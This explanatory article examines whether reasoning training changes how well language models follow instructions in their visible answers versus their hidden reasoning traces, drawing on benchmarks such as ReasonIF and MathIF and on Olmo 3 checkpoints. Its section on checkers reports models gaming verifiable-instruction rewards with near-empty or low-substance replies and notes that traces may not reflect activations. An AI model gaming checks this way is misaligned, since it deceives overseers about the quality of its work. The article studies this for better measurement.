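# Does reasoning training change a model's control over what it says, as well as over its hidden reasoning?

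## The question and the three places where control can be measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Asked for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two and a half hours, it may write several paragraphs of trial calculation before giving a short reply of 72 km/h. Many products show the user the reply and hide the working. Developers create reasoning models by training an existing model further on mathematics, programming and similar problems, which can improve its performance substantially. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose about fivefold over one such training run.

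Users also give these models instructions that have little to do with reaching the right result, such as staying under 100 words, writing in French or using no commas. The question is whether the training that improves problem solving also changes how well a model follows such instructions, and whether any change appears in the visible reply, the hidden working, or both. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, found that six reasoning models followed instructions about the hidden working 15.6% of the time on average, against 57.3% for the same instructions about the reply. These figures come from finished models, so they don't show whether or how training changed control over either text.

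### One model, two texts, and the numbers underneath

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the text so far, the model computes a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then recalculates these lists by mixing in information from earlier tokens' lists and multiplying by the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. DeepSeek-V3, the model family DeepSeek-R1 comes from, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to compute each token.

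The lists of numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations are computed anew for every token. They never appear as words, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them.

This loop stays the same when the model moves from working to reply. DeepSeek-AI used a template that tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model uses the same weights to write the opening marker, the working, the closing marker and then the reply. The closing marker is just another token, which the model may produce sooner or later. Kwon and colleagues use such markers to divide a model's output into the reasoning trace, which is the text between the thinking markers, and the answer, which is everything after it. The answer is thus the whole text that the user sees,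 including any explanation. The bare figure, 72 in the train example, is better called the result.

The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training aimed at either one can change the other. But the model also reads the markers that separate them and can learn to write differently on each side, so training could change one without changing the other. The architecture does not determine which of these happens, so this has to be measured.

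A model's "hidden thinking" can mean its trace, which is ordinary text that a company has chosen not to display, or its activations, which researchers often call "hidden states". Kwon and colleagues had to leave out the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic because, as of October 2025, the companies' interfaces did not supply the traces. The activations produce the trace, but the trace is an incomplete record of them, because later tokens draw on the numbers computed at earlier tokens as well as on the words written there. A model could therefore write about one thing in its trace while its activations carry information about another, so a finding about traces can't be assumed to hold for activations.

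### What reasoning training rewards

Most reasoning training uses two methods, alone or in sequence. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given texts. At each position in an example, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the token there more likely. For reasoning models, each example consists of a problem, a long trace and an answer. At one stage, DeepSeek-AI used about 800,000 examples averaging roughly 5,400 tokens, and about 600,000 of them were reasoning problems.

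Every token in such an example is a training target, so SFT teaches a writing style as well as a way of solving problems. DeepSeek-AI deliberately shaped this style by discarding traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, and by asking for short paragraphs and a conversational tone. A model trained on these traces learns to write in that style by default, but it practices departing from it on request only if some examples pair an instruction about the trace with a trace that follows it.

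The second method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the term. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models used a second model, trained to predict human preferences, to score responses. RLVR replaces that model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it verifies that the response is correct and no reward otherwise.

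The reward still has to become a change in the weights. A common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-AI went on to use for R1. The model writes several responses to the same question (16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs) and the program scores each one. Response number *i*, with reward $r_i$, then receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

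where *G* is the number of responses in the group. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If every response passes, or every response fails, all the rewards equal the mean and the question gives the model no direction in which to move.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the train question, and the program checks only whether the result is 72.

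| Sample | Trace | Answer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long, many commas | one line, no commas | 72 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | terse, no commas | two paragraphs, commas | 72 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | long, many commas | one line, no commas | 77 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | terse, no commas | two paragraphs, commas | 70 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes one of the two traces with commas more likely and the other less likely. The same holds for the two answers with commas, the long traces and the one-line answers. The reward does not depend on style, format or wording, and in this group the update does not favor one choice of these over another on balance.

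Real groups are rarely so balanced. If both correct samples had come with long traces full of commas, and both wrong ones with short traces, the same reward would have made commas more likely. The advantage applies to the whole response, so the update reinforces the punctuation along with the calculation. A reward that doesn't depend on wording can therefore still shift the wording toward whatever happens to accompany correct results.

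Something like this may have happened with language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to the two languages in the underlying model's training data, and the reward for correct results did not discourage it. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a second reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which might protect old wording habits. But the penalty was small in these runs, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the protection was probably weak over a run of 10,400 steps.

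The label "RLVR" is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned to obey, which depends on the text each reward scores. In DeepSeek-R1's later training, the language reward scored the trace, the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary (to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning), and the harmlessness reward scored both. Preferences about how a helpful text should look thus affected the answer directly but the trace only indirectly, which is one reason to expect the two to diverge.

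A developer can also directly reward a model for following instructions. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in the *Tulu 3* mixture carried instructions that a program could check, each with its own checker. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of reward with a reward for correct answers. They trained two branches from the same models, one with a mathematics checker, which doesn't restrict how the model reaches the solution, and one with a checker for explicit constraints on the response.

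RLVR does not require a reasoning trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a training prompt that tells the model to answer directly with no preamble, explanation or reasoning. Rewarding results and having the model write a trace are therefore separate factors, and either could cause a change in control.

### Control, accuracy and habit

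Control here means obeying an instruction that the model could have ignored. One example is "solve this without using commas", which researchers call a verifiable instruction because a program can check it, in this case by searching for one character. For a reasoning model the instruction is ambiguous, because it could apply to the reasoning trace or to the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the comma rule to the "entire response" in a benchmark of mathematics problems with added constraints. Kwon and colleagues worded it for the trace ("When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas") and ran the same questions and instructions a second time with the answer as the target.

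Their design gives two measures. Answer control is the share of answers without a comma when the model is told to avoid commas in its answer. Trace control is the share of traces without a comma when the model is told to avoid commas in its trace. Commas in the trace do not affect the measure of answer control.

Both measures are separate from accuracy. Kwon and colleagues report a case in which DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason about the sum of 10 and 5 in fewer than five words. Its trace ran well past the limit, but its answer of 15 was correct. Conversely, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading models can earn full marks on instruction-following benchmarks with responses that have little substance. Even an empty response satisfies a ban on commas. Fu and colleagues therefore score the correctness of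 the result separately from the constraints, and other tests of this kind should too.

A model can also pass a test out of habit, which is easier to overlook. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave only the final result as its answer. On the train question it would presumably write "72" and pass the comma test whether or not the instruction had any effect, so the pass would not be evidence of control. For their word-limit instruction, Kwon and colleagues dealt with this problem by setting a separate limit for each model and each source of questions, at the 20th percentile of the lengths the model wrote with no instruction. A model that ignores the limit should then pass about 20% of the time, and only a score above that is evidence of control.

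For commas, the equivalent is to run the same questions without the instruction and count how many texts have no commas anyway. Suppose the instruction raises the share of answers without commas from 90% to 92%, and the share of traces without commas from 2% to 30%. The instruction changed the traces much more, but someone who saw only the 92% and the 30% would wrongly conclude that the user can steer the answers more than the traces.

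The third place to measure control is in the activations. Activations contain no punctuation, so the comma rule can't be used here, and the test has to instruct the model to think about something or to avoid thinking about it. Representation control is how far such an instruction changes the activations. There is some reason to think that activations reflect whether a model follows instructions. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heo and colleagues, who found internal representations that correlate with instruction following and could improve it by shifting those representations in certain directions. Inferring from text to activations still requires care. Wei and colleagues sort responses by whether they open with step-by-step working or a direct answer, and they note that these labels describe only the visible opening, not the model's internal state.

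### What training could do to control

Imagine the comma test before and after reasoning training, on the same questions and with habit subtracted. For the trace, the "before" model has to be one that will write some working when prompted, or there is nothing to compare. The results that matter to someone who relies on a model to do as told are these:

- Both kinds of text control fall. Better problem solving has then come at the price of general obedience, and users would have to check anything they had specified, wherever it applied.
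- Answer control falls and trace control holds. Users would feel this at once, because the answer is the text they read or pass on to other software.
- Trace control falls and answer control holds. Most users would notice nothing, while those who need the trace short, in their own language or in a format they can audit would have lost a means of steering it.
- Neither changes. Low obedience in the trace would then be something the model had before the training, and a user could judge the reasoning version from tests of its predecessor.
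- One rises. A rise in answer control is a plain gain for most users, whereas a rise confined to the trace helps only those who give instructions about the reasoning.

Measuring the activations would help to explain a loss of control over what the model says or over its hidden reasoning. If an instruction changed the activations as much after training as before, but the text followed it less often, the loss would probably lie somewhere between what the model represents and what it writes. If the instruction also changed the activations less than before, some of the loss would have occurred earlier.

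Fu and colleagues report that both SFT on long traces and reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning often lower obedience, which would rule out the fourth result for the models concerned. According to Kwon and colleagues, however, earlier benchmarks of obedience constrained only the answer. A fall on those benchmarks is compatible with both the first and second results, and telling them apart requires a test that applies the same instruction to the reasoning and the answer.

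## Scoring the answer and the reasoning trace on the same instructions

To score the reasoning trace and the answer on the same instructions, the tester chooses verifiable instructions, attaches them to problems with known solutions, tells the model which part of its output each instruction applies to, and runs a checker on only that part. This is easy to program, but small decisions at each step can create or hide a gap between how well the model follows instructions in the trace and in the answer.

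The instructions should make sense for both the answer and the trace, as a ban on commas, a word limit or a required language does. They should also be of several types, each scored separately, because the scores can move in opposite directions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran nine models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction, with the models' built-in thinking switched on and then off. The weights were the same both times, so the experiment tests the effect of using a trace, not the effect of reasoning training. With thinking on, the share of fully compliant answers from five Qwen3 models fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, yet 10–20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Thinking lowered compliance with instructions about exact local form, which one stray punctuation mark can break, and raised it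 for instructions that require counting or coordination across the whole answer.

Senthil Kumar drew up these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split is partly built in for those models. Four models from another family, Hunyuan, provide a fairer test, and they showed the same split, with counting and coordination gaining 10.6 to 20.1 points and exact form losing 5.3 to 9.6. Thinking could therefore look harmful on a benchmark with many punctuation rules and useful on one with many counting rules. There is also no agreed list of which instruction types benefit. *When Thinking Fails*, a study of more than 20 models prompted to reason step by step, found that reasoning often helped with formatting and lexical precision and hurt when the model neglected simple constraints or added unnecessary content.

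### Scoring one response by hand

Suppose the earlier train question (180 km in two and a half hours) comes with three instructions about the answer: use no commas, write fewer than 20 words, and use only capital letters. The model writes this trace: "Okay, 180 divided by 2.5. 2.5 times 70 is 175, leaving 5, and 5 over 2.5 is 2. So 72." It then answers: "180 KM IN 2.5 HOURS, SO THE AVERAGE SPEED IS 72 KM/H."

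| Instruction | Checker run on the answer | Checker run on the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | fail (1 comma) | fail (4 commas) |
| Fewer than 20 words | pass (12 words) | fail (32 words) |
| Capital letters only | pass | fail |
| Share met | 2/3 | 0 |
| All met? | no | no |

Hard accuracy is the share of responses that meet all their instructions. Soft accuracy is the share of instructions that a response meets, averaged over responses. This response meets two of its three instructions, so it scores 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. The last column shows that if the tester forgets to remove the trace, the same response appears to meet none.

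Senthil Kumar reports similar measures, called prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. Instruction-level accuracy differs slightly from soft accuracy as defined here, because it pools all instructions instead of averaging the scores of individual responses. If one response meets two of its three instructions and another meets its only instruction, soft accuracy is the mean of 0.67 and 1, or 83%, while the pooled figure is three instructions out of four, or 75%.

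The choice between hard and soft accuracy matters more. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, its hard accuracy is 73%. If training lowers the 90% to 80%, soft accuracy falls by 10 points, while hard accuracy falls by 22, to 51%. Hard accuracy on prompts with three instructions also can't be compared with a score on prompts with one.

### ReasonIF's results

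ReasonIF, the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, has one instruction per prompt, so hard and soft accuracy are the same. Each instruction is one of six types. The 300 problems come from five existing collections: grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K, 53 problems), multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge, 59), two sets of competition mathematics (AMC, 54, and the harder AIME, 61) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, 73). Kwon and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B.

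All six models scored lower in their reasoning traces than in their answers, with overall scores of 15.6% and 57.3%. Qwen3-235B had the highest answer score, 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% in its traces. The gap also appeared when Kwon and colleagues broke the results down by instruction type and question source.

The instruction types differed greatly in how often traces complied and in how often a model would comply without trying. The last column below gives estimates based on the benchmark's design. Kwon and colleagues did not measure these values.

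| Instruction | Prompts | Compliance in traces | Expected if the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only a given language | 52 | above 27% for all six models, 100% for DeepSeek-R1 | about 27% if it always reasons in English |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | lower than in answers | about 20% for GPT-OSS-120B, probably less for others |
| End with an exact disclaimer | 49 | lower than in answers; 0 for GPT-OSS-20B | about 0 |
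| Wrap the text in JSON, a data format | 47 | 0 for all six | about 0 |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | 0 for all six | about 0 |
| Use no commas | 56 | lower than in answers | low in a long trace, higher in a short answer |

The zeros for JSON and capital letters are the clearest result in the benchmark, since nobody writes a page of capitals by habit. GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON in 75% of its answers, so for that model at least the format itself was not the obstacle. (Together AI's *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025), a blog post about the same benchmark, puts the best model at a few percent on these two types instead of zero. The difference hardly matters.)

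The language scores are harder to interpret because 14 of the 52 prompts asked for English, which is also the language of the questions. A model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would score 27%, so a score slightly above that is weak evidence of control. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is strong evidence. It also accounts for most of that model's overall trace score, since 52 passes out of 300 are worth 17.3 points and no model scored above 25 overall. Language is the property of the trace that DeepSeek-AI rewarded directly in training, which fits the idea that a model learns to control the properties it is rewarded for, but one model and one type of instruction can't establish that.

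Compliance in the trace was also lower on harder problems. For each model, Kwon and colleagues correlated the share of correct results with the share of compliant traces across the five sources. The correlation was positive for all six models, averaging 0.78 and ranging from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B. Harder problems usually produce longer traces, so they also adjusted for length. This reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but made almost no difference for three of the other four.

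Each of these correlations is based on five points, and each point on 53 to 73 prompts spread over six instruction types, whose pass rates range from 0 to 100%. If a source happened to receive more of the language prompts, models would appear to comply more on that source. Harder problems may well reduce compliance, but these data provide little evidence of how much.

### Compliance by accident

Kwon and colleagues built a chance rate into the test only for the word limit, which they set at the 20th percentile of normal trace lengths, so about 20% of traces would meet it without the instruction. A fixed limit would be much harder to interpret, because 400 words might be more than enough for one model on arithmetic and far too few for another on competition problems.

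The main text of the paper describes a separate limit for each model, but according to the appendix, every model's limits came from GPT-OSS-120B, which typically writes the shortest traces of the six. The 20% chance rate therefore applies only to GPT-OSS-120B. A wordier model that ignored the limit would pass less often, perhaps almost never, so a score of 15% could show real control in DeepSeek-R1 but none in GPT-OSS-120B.

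The chance rate for answers is different again. One published prompt sets a limit of 860 words on a competition problem, which a trace can easily exceed but a written-up solution would rarely come near. Some of the gap between trace and answer on this instruction is therefore probably due to answers usually being shorter. How much is unknown, because Kwon and colleagues ran the prompts without instructions only to set the limits.

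A second experiment shows how accidental compliance can look like improvement. When a trace broke its instruction, Kwon and colleagues told the model, showed it the trace and let it try again. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points, though no model reached 45%. Average compliance could not have fallen, because only failures got a second attempt. The gain was especially large for the word limit, but the team notes that models often write less the second time anyway, because the conversation already contains most of the work.

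The remedy is a baseline run without the instruction, with the checker applied to both texts. There are two common ways to use it. One is to subtract it. The other also divides by the room that was left for improvement:

$$c = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

where *p* is the pass rate with the instruction and *b* the pass rate without it. If a model either obeys or writes what it would have written anyway, *c* estimates how often it obeys.

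In the previous section's comma example (90% to 92% in answers, 2% to 30% in traces), subtraction gives a gain of 2 points for answers and 28 for traces. The formula gives 20% for answers and 29% for traces, because only a tenth of the answers had any commas to remove. The formula's comparison is fairer but much less certain, since a small error in the 90% or the 92% would change the 20% a lot. It's better to avoid this problem by choosing instructions that a model rarely satisfies by habit in either text, such as writing in capital letters or ending with a fixed phrase.

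### Checking the wrong text

Removing the trace before checking the answer, as Senthil Kumar does, prevents the error in the hand-scored example. A less obvious version of the error occurs when the model applies an instruction to a different part of the output than the tester intended. ReasonIF's trace instructions begin "When reasoning", with no explanation in the prompt that this means the hidden text. Together AI's post includes a trace in which GPT-OSS-120B, told to use only Spanish when reasoning, works through a geometry problem in English and then writes "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer." The checker correctly fails the trace, but the model seems to have applied the instruction to the answer rather than ignored it.

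Kwon and colleagues tested for this in three models, GLM-4.5-Air and two trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using a prompt that tells the model to put its reasoning between the thinking markers. They found no significant difference. They didn't run this test on either GPT-OSS model, so the doubt remains for the family that produced the Spanish example.

A tester can catch such cases by running the checker on both the answer and the trace under each instruction, which yields four scores instead of two. If an instruction about the trace changes the answer but not the trace, the model can follow the instruction but has applied it in the wrong place. If it changes neither, the model has not followed it at all. ReasonIF's prompts are openly licensed, so anyone can add the two missing scores for models whose traces are available.

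The two conditions in ReasonIF also differ in more than whether the rule applies to the trace or the answer. In the answer condition, the model is told to write out its reasoning again in the visible reply, between a separate pair of tags, and to apply the rule there. Without this step, many answers would be a bare number, which trivially satisfies most format rules. But the comparison is then between a first attempt at a problem and a write-up of a solution the model has already found. The model can also use its trace to plan the format of the answer, but it has no earlier text in which to plan the format of the trace. Some of the 42-point gap may reflect this order of writing rather than any special weakness in the trace.

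All-or-nothing checks add to the gap because longer texts have more chances to fail. Suppose a model told to avoid commas still uses them in 1% of its sentences, in both the trace and the answer. A 10-sentence answer would pass about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power) and a 300-sentence trace about 5% of the time, even though the model's control per sentence is the same. Comparing commas per hundred words with and without the instruction would show that the model had changed its writing in both places. Where models scored zero on the capital-letters instruction, a similar count would distinguish those that followed it with lapses from those that never followed it at all.

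Truncation can also lead the checker to score the wrong text. Kwon and colleagues stopped every output at 16,384 tokens, which long traces on competition problems can reach, and they do not say how they scored outputs that hit the cap. If the cap falls in the middle of a trace, the model never writes an answer. An empty answer passes the no-comma and word-limit checks but fails the disclaimer and JSON checks. The unfinished trace can pass the language or comma check, but the model has had no chance to add a closing phrase.

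The token cap may have affected the results on difficulty. Qwen3-235B's gap between answer and trace was 69.8 points on GSM8K and 26.2 points on AIME. Unless its traces followed the instructions more often on AIME, which would go against the general pattern, its answer score must have fallen by at least 43.6 points from GSM8K to AIME. Hard problems could have weakened its control over the answer that much, or it could have often run out of tokens on AIME. A test should report how many outputs reached the cap, separately for each model and source, and give the scores with and without them. This matters even more when comparing a model before and after reasoning training, because the later version usually writes longer traces and will hit the same cap more often.

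### Passing the checker while saying little

A response can also pass the constraint check while handling the request badly. Yoon and colleagues used IFBench, a benchmark that adds checkable constraints to ordinary requests, and had three language models rate how well each response dealt with the request itself, on a scale of 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to one request scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which earned full marks from the checker but only 2.00 from the judges. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores.

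The problem gets worse when the checker supplies the reward in training. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on that reward alone. Constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, which a test that counted only passes would have recorded as a large gain in control, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 2.05 points. These ratings come from a single judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exact values should be read with some caution. Response length, which can be measured without a judge, fell from 485 tokens to 152 for the smallest model.

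Problems with a known result offer some protection, because the tester can count a response as successful only if it obeys the instruction and gets the right result. This works less well for traces, because a model could satisfy a comma ban by leaving its trace almost empty, do all its working in the answer, and still get the right result. Reports should therefore give the trace's length beside its score, and a test of comma use or capital letters should require a minimum amount of working in the trace for a pass. A word limit can't have the same safeguard, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

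### Whether format rules stand in for tone and content

People who want to steer what a model says usually care about more than formatting. They may want it to sound like a patient teacher, argue one side of a case or stay in character as a ship's captain. Testers use format rules because a program can check them easily. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a request for an academic tone, which has no clear-cut check.

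There is direct evidence that format scores are a poor substitute for broader measures of instruction following. Yoon and colleagues scored their five configurations on ComplexBench, which rates format constraints separately from constraints on meaning ("semantic") and on usefulness ("utility"). After training on the checker's reward, semantic and utility scores fell in all five configurations, while format scores rose in four and were flat in the fifth. For Tulu 3 8B, format went from 51.4 to 55.4, semantic from 60.8 to 56.4 and utility from 58.9 to 50.0. Format scores alone would have suggested that the models had become easier to steer in four of the five configurations. The training rewarded format rules, which makes such a split most likely, and ordinary reasoning training might keep the scores closer together.

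Research on role-play comes closer to testing tone. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, compared 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step tended to lower scores on four of the benchmarks and raise them on the other two. Models built for reasoning generally did poorly, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse than their original counterparts. The team then examined 50 cases per benchmark in which step-by-step prompting had lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They attributed the drops to divided attention and to the formal, structured style of the reasoning carrying over into replies that should have been vivid and in character.

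That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the style of the trace carries over into the answer. But the team looked only at cases where reasoning had hurt, and in a model that was prompted to reason, not trained to. Several of the benchmarks also measure something other than tone. In one, the model picks a character's motive from a list of options, so it could lose points without sounding less like the character. Two others score the overlap between the model's words and a reference reply. The finished models being compared can also differ in their chat training as well as their reasoning training, which is a weakness of any such comparison.

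*Thinking in Character* (2025) tries to correct the drift by training a model to adapt its reasoning style to the scene. It also reports that a version which simply produced long traces was less coherent and less effective than the plain model trained on reasoning examples, so more reasoning is not a remedy by itself, at least in that set-up. Because the main intervention deliberately trains for style, it doesn't show how reasoning training affects style when style isn't a training target.

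The closest evidence on RLVR comes from *PerMix-RLVR* (2026). When models were assigned the role of a kindergartener, judges found an RLVR-trained model less "kindergartener-like" than a baseline without RLVR. The paper also finds that RLVR is associated with more stable performance on checkable tasks when the prompt assigns a persona. Both findings could arise because the persona has less effect on the RLVR-trained model's output, which would make its problem-solving more consistent and its role-play less convincing.

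The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose training maximizes the reward for correct results minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{V(z)/\beta}$$

where *x* is the problem, *z* is the model's reasoning with its final result, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and *V* is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Every correct response gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so a style gains or loses only through how often it leads to correct results, as commas did under GRPO. Imagine a model that reasons in a childlike voice half the time and in a plain one the other half, and gets 40% right in the first and 80% in the second. With a small β, nearly all the probability ends up on correct responses, and the childlike share falls from a half to 0.4/(0.4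 + 0.8), or a third.

The formula describes problems posed without a persona, so it predicts a change in the model's default style. It doesn't measure control, because a model could stop using a style by default and still be able to adopt it when asked. The kindergartener comparison tests this ability directly, but for only one persona. The paper itself says only that RLVR "may attenuate" fidelity to a role and that it "correlates" with stability.

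None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning training on control over tone or persona, and none scores the trace and the answer separately on the same persona instruction. A study that did both would need judges who rate the traces and answers without knowing which model wrote them, a baseline with no persona in the prompt, and two models that differ only in reasoning training.

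## Choosing models that differ only in their training

Few released models differ only in reasoning training. A company's reasoning model and its chat model may also differ in size, pretraining data, the number of instruction-following examples they were trained on, and the length of their outputs. Any of these could change how often a model follows an instruction such as avoiding commas. Comparing the two models can therefore help a user choose one for tasks that require following instructions, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

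### What a ranking of finished models can show

Scores on MathIF, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, illustrate the problem, because neither a model's size nor its training method predicts them well. The benchmark has 420 mathematics problems, split equally among those with one, two and three instructions. Across 23 reasoning models, hard accuracy (the share of problems on which a model follows every instruction) ranged from 7.62% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to 50.71% for Qwen3-14B. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 43.81%, about the same as Qwen3-4B at 44.05%. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 42.62%, while s1-32B scored 20.95%, although both have 32 billion parameters and were trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

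Even the order of the two larger Qwen3 models is uncertain. The smaller of the two led by 6.9 points overall, but they were close on prompts with a single instruction, at 63.57% and 61.43%. Most of the lead comes from prompts with three instructions, where the smaller model passed 67 of 140 and the larger one 49, and those prompts use only 15 combinations of instructions. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 3.4 points. The lead would then be about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

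The ranking also depends on which problems are used. Qwen3-32B followed all its instructions on 73.33% of the grade-school problems from GSM8K and 18.33% of the AIME competition problems. OlympicCoder-32B, a model built for competition programming, did so on 36.67% of the GSM8K problems and 38.33% of the AIME problems. A benchmark with more AIME problems would have put OlympicCoder ahead.

Explanations drawn from such a ranking are weak for the same reason. Fu and colleagues note that models that don't separate their reasoning from their answer generally did worse than others of similar size, and suggest that the missing boundary may be to blame. Only three such models appear in the results. Two are mathematics specialists, and the third was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one that has learned to continue text but has had no chat training). Narrow data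 or missing chat training could explain their scores just as well. Another model trained this way, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 15.47%, but it may have followed instructions poorly even before the reinforcement learning.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is more informative because it pairs three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models their developers started from. On IFEval, the score fell from 90.38% to 78.74% for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, from 80.96% to 58.04% for s1-32B, and from 80.03% to 57.11% for OlympicCoder-32B. On FollowBench, which uses another language model as the judge, scores fell by 8.7 to 12.6 points. Size and starting weights are the same within each pair, so something in the later training, or in the traces it taught the models to write, must account for most of the loss. But the paper doesn't mention removing the traces before scoring,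 and leaving them in would be enough to make responses fail many of the checks. The later training may also have contained few examples of following instructions, so the models could have lost some of that skill through lack of practice, whatever the new examples taught. Fu and colleagues also ran their own training experiments, where they could control more of these factors.

### Following one run from checkpoint to checkpoint

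Two neighboring checkpoints from one training run have the same size and architecture and share all the training before the stage that separates them, so the difference between them is the effect of that stage. But each stage usually introduces both a new method and new data, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that suits this kind of test. The Allen Institute for AI released the models in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with their intermediate checkpoints, training data and code. The Think models write a trace before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, and then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models, which answer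 directly, started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and went through three similar stages on data without traces.

| Checkpoint | IFEval, 7B | IFBench, 7B | IFEval, 32B | IFBench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think after SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 83.7 | 37.0 |
| Think after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 82.3 | 34.4 |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Think after a longer run (Olmo 3.1) | not reported | not reported | 93.8 | 68.1 |
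| Instruct after SFT | 81.7 | 27.4 | 87.7 | 29.7 |
| Instruct after DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 87.3 | 36.3 |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 32.3 | 88.8 | 39.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues removed the traces before scoring, so these scores measure only control over the answer. (Another table in the same report gives 83.9 and 80.6 on IFEval for the first two 32B Think checkpoints.) In the Think models, DPO lowered all four scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points. IFEval scores typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs, so any one of these drops could be noise, but a small real loss is plausible because the scores fell across sizes and benchmarks.

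Scores rise much more during reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that learning to reason improves control, because this stage also trained the model to follow constraints. About 30,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts carried up to five checkable constraints, some of them from IFEval, and the model earned the reward only if its response met every constraint in its prompt. IFBench is the better test here because its constraints were not in the training set, and scores rose there too.

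The longer run shows that problem solving and answer control can improve together when the training rewards both. Between step 750 and step 2,300 of the 32B run, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, while the IFBench score rose by 20.5 points. The run does not show how rewarding mathematics alone would have affected the same model.

The finished base model is also an imperfect "before" model, because it has already had some reasoning training. The institute put instruction data and thinking traces into a late phase of the base model's training to prepare it for the later stages. A tester could use a checkpoint from before that phase, but it would probably follow so few instructions that there would be little control to measure.

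### Branches from one starting point

To separate the effects of training data from those of training method, a developer can train several copies of one model and change only one thing between them. Ettinger and colleagues did this while choosing their SFT data. They started each copy from a checkpoint of an earlier model, then trained one on 100,000 reasoning examples and the others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 of another kind.

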